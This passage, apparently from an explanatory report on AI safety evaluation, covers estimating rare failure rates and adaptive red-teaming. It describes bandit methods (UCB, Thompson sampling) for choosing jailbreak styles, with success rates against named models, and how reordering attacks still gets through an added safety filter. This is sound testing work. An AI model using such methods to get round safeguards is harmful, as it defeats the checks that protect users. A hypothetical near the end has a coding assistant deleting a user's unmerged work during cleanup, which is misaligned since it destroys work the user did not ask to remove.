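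In a simulation, adding the risk score to the formula made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by a further 15% or so, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring items then had very large weights. When the researchers made the risk model less accurate, the estimate became noisier but remained unbiased. A company can therefore use an imperfect risk model to choose what to label, as long as it doesn't rely on the model too heavily.

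Mistaken labels do more damage. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views show a violation and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, about half of the reported violations are false. The coding team's problem would be worse. If its reviewers wrongly called one ordinary action in 1,000 a failure, they would report about nine false failures among 9,355 labels, and the estimate would rise from 60 per million to more than 1,000 per million. This is a strong reason to recheck every reported failure.

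### Letting each result choose the next test

People who attack a system to find its weaknesses seldom know beforehand which methods will work, but they can use each result to choose the next test. Mathematicians call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. A tester can exploit, by repeating what has worked so far, or explore, by trying something whose odds are still uncertain. A tester who only exploits may spend the whole budget on the first weakness found, while one who only explores never follows up a discovery.

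In *Red-Bandit* (2025), Ziakas, Loo and colleagues tried two ways of balancing repetition of successful attack styles with exploration of others. One repeats the most successful style 90% of the time and picks a style at random otherwise. The other, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to each style's success rate, with larger bonuses for styles tested less. Against GPT-4o, the UCB version succeeded on 29.8% of requests with one attempt and 93.3% with ten. A competing method without this adaptation succeeded on 48.2% with one attempt and 82.4% with ten. Exploration lowers the success rate at first and helps only if enough attempts follow, but the methods also used different attack generators, and the researchers counted any reply without certain refusal phrases as a success. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a team that used UCB and three other planners in a competition with a limited number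 of interactions.

Microsoft's CART uses a third rule, Thompson sampling, to choose which category of risk to test. In Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, a category with f failures in n tests gets a random score drawn from

Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1),

a distribution over the failure rates that would fit those results. The category with the highest score gets the next test. Suppose the team has found 6 failures in 20 tests of password handling and has never tested database commands. Database commands would get the next test 68% of the time, because their failure rate could be anything. If their first five tests found no failures, that would drop to 13%. Each new test must also differ from earlier ones in ways such as language or setting, so that the program doesn't keep finding the same failure.

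CART found more failures than a fixed set of test cases on every model for which the researchers had a comparison. The gap was widest for agents that use tools, where the fixed cases found almost no failures. The random score depends only on the number of failures, so a category full of trivial failures could use up much of the budget. The coding team could reduce this by counting hours of harm instead of failures.

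Past results can save a lot of exploration, but they go out of date. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares ways of ordering 30 known attacks when a tester can make only five attempts per request. On GPT-5.2, trying them in order of past success worked on 77% of requests. With an added safety filter, the same order worked on only 19%. The attack that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the seventh became the best. Combining an AI model's ranking with feedback from earlier requests raised success to 34.6%. The filter did stop many attacks, but a tester who kept to the old order would have missed almost half of the requests that were still vulnerable.

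Feedback was less useful where the old order still worked. On Gemma-4-26B, Thompson sampling succeeded at the first attempt on 49.8% of requests, compared with 59% for the old order. With no past results to go on, Thompson sampling did much better than a random order. On GPT-5.2 without the filter, it succeeded within five attempts on 64% of requests, compared with 19% for the random order.

Testers also have to choose between many cheap tests and a few expensive ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* used forecasts to choose which of two models should write the test requests, when one cost 10 to 100 times as much as the other. Choosing this way was right 63% of the time, a small gain over the 54% from always choosing the model that was better more often.

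### Why failures per attempt is not a failure rate

A bandit algorithm is designed to find failures, while Neyman allocation is designed to reduce the error in an estimate. For the two groups at the start of this section, a bandit would soon put nearly every label on flagged traffic, and about 5% of its tests would find a failure. The assistant's real failure rate is 0.006%, more than 800 times lower.

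The result also depends on which model writes the tests. Zhang and colleagues tested one model, Kimi K2.6, with 49 pairings of seven AI models as test writers and judges. The share of tests that found a failure ranged from 8.1% to 77%. The choice of test writer explained 74% of the variation and the choice of judge about 6%. If a developer's measured failure rate rises from 20% to 40% after an update, the new version may be less safe or the search may have improved, and reweighting invented tests can't show which.

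The team can sometimes turn a failure it discovers into a group of actions it can measure. Suppose a search finds that the assistant deletes unmerged work when a user asks it to tidy up old branches. The team can write a program to look for such requests in its logs. If 400 of the last million actions match, W is 0.0004, and labelling a random sample of 100 matches would give a first estimate of p. If none match, W is still a judgement about future use, but the team now knows which requests to watch for.
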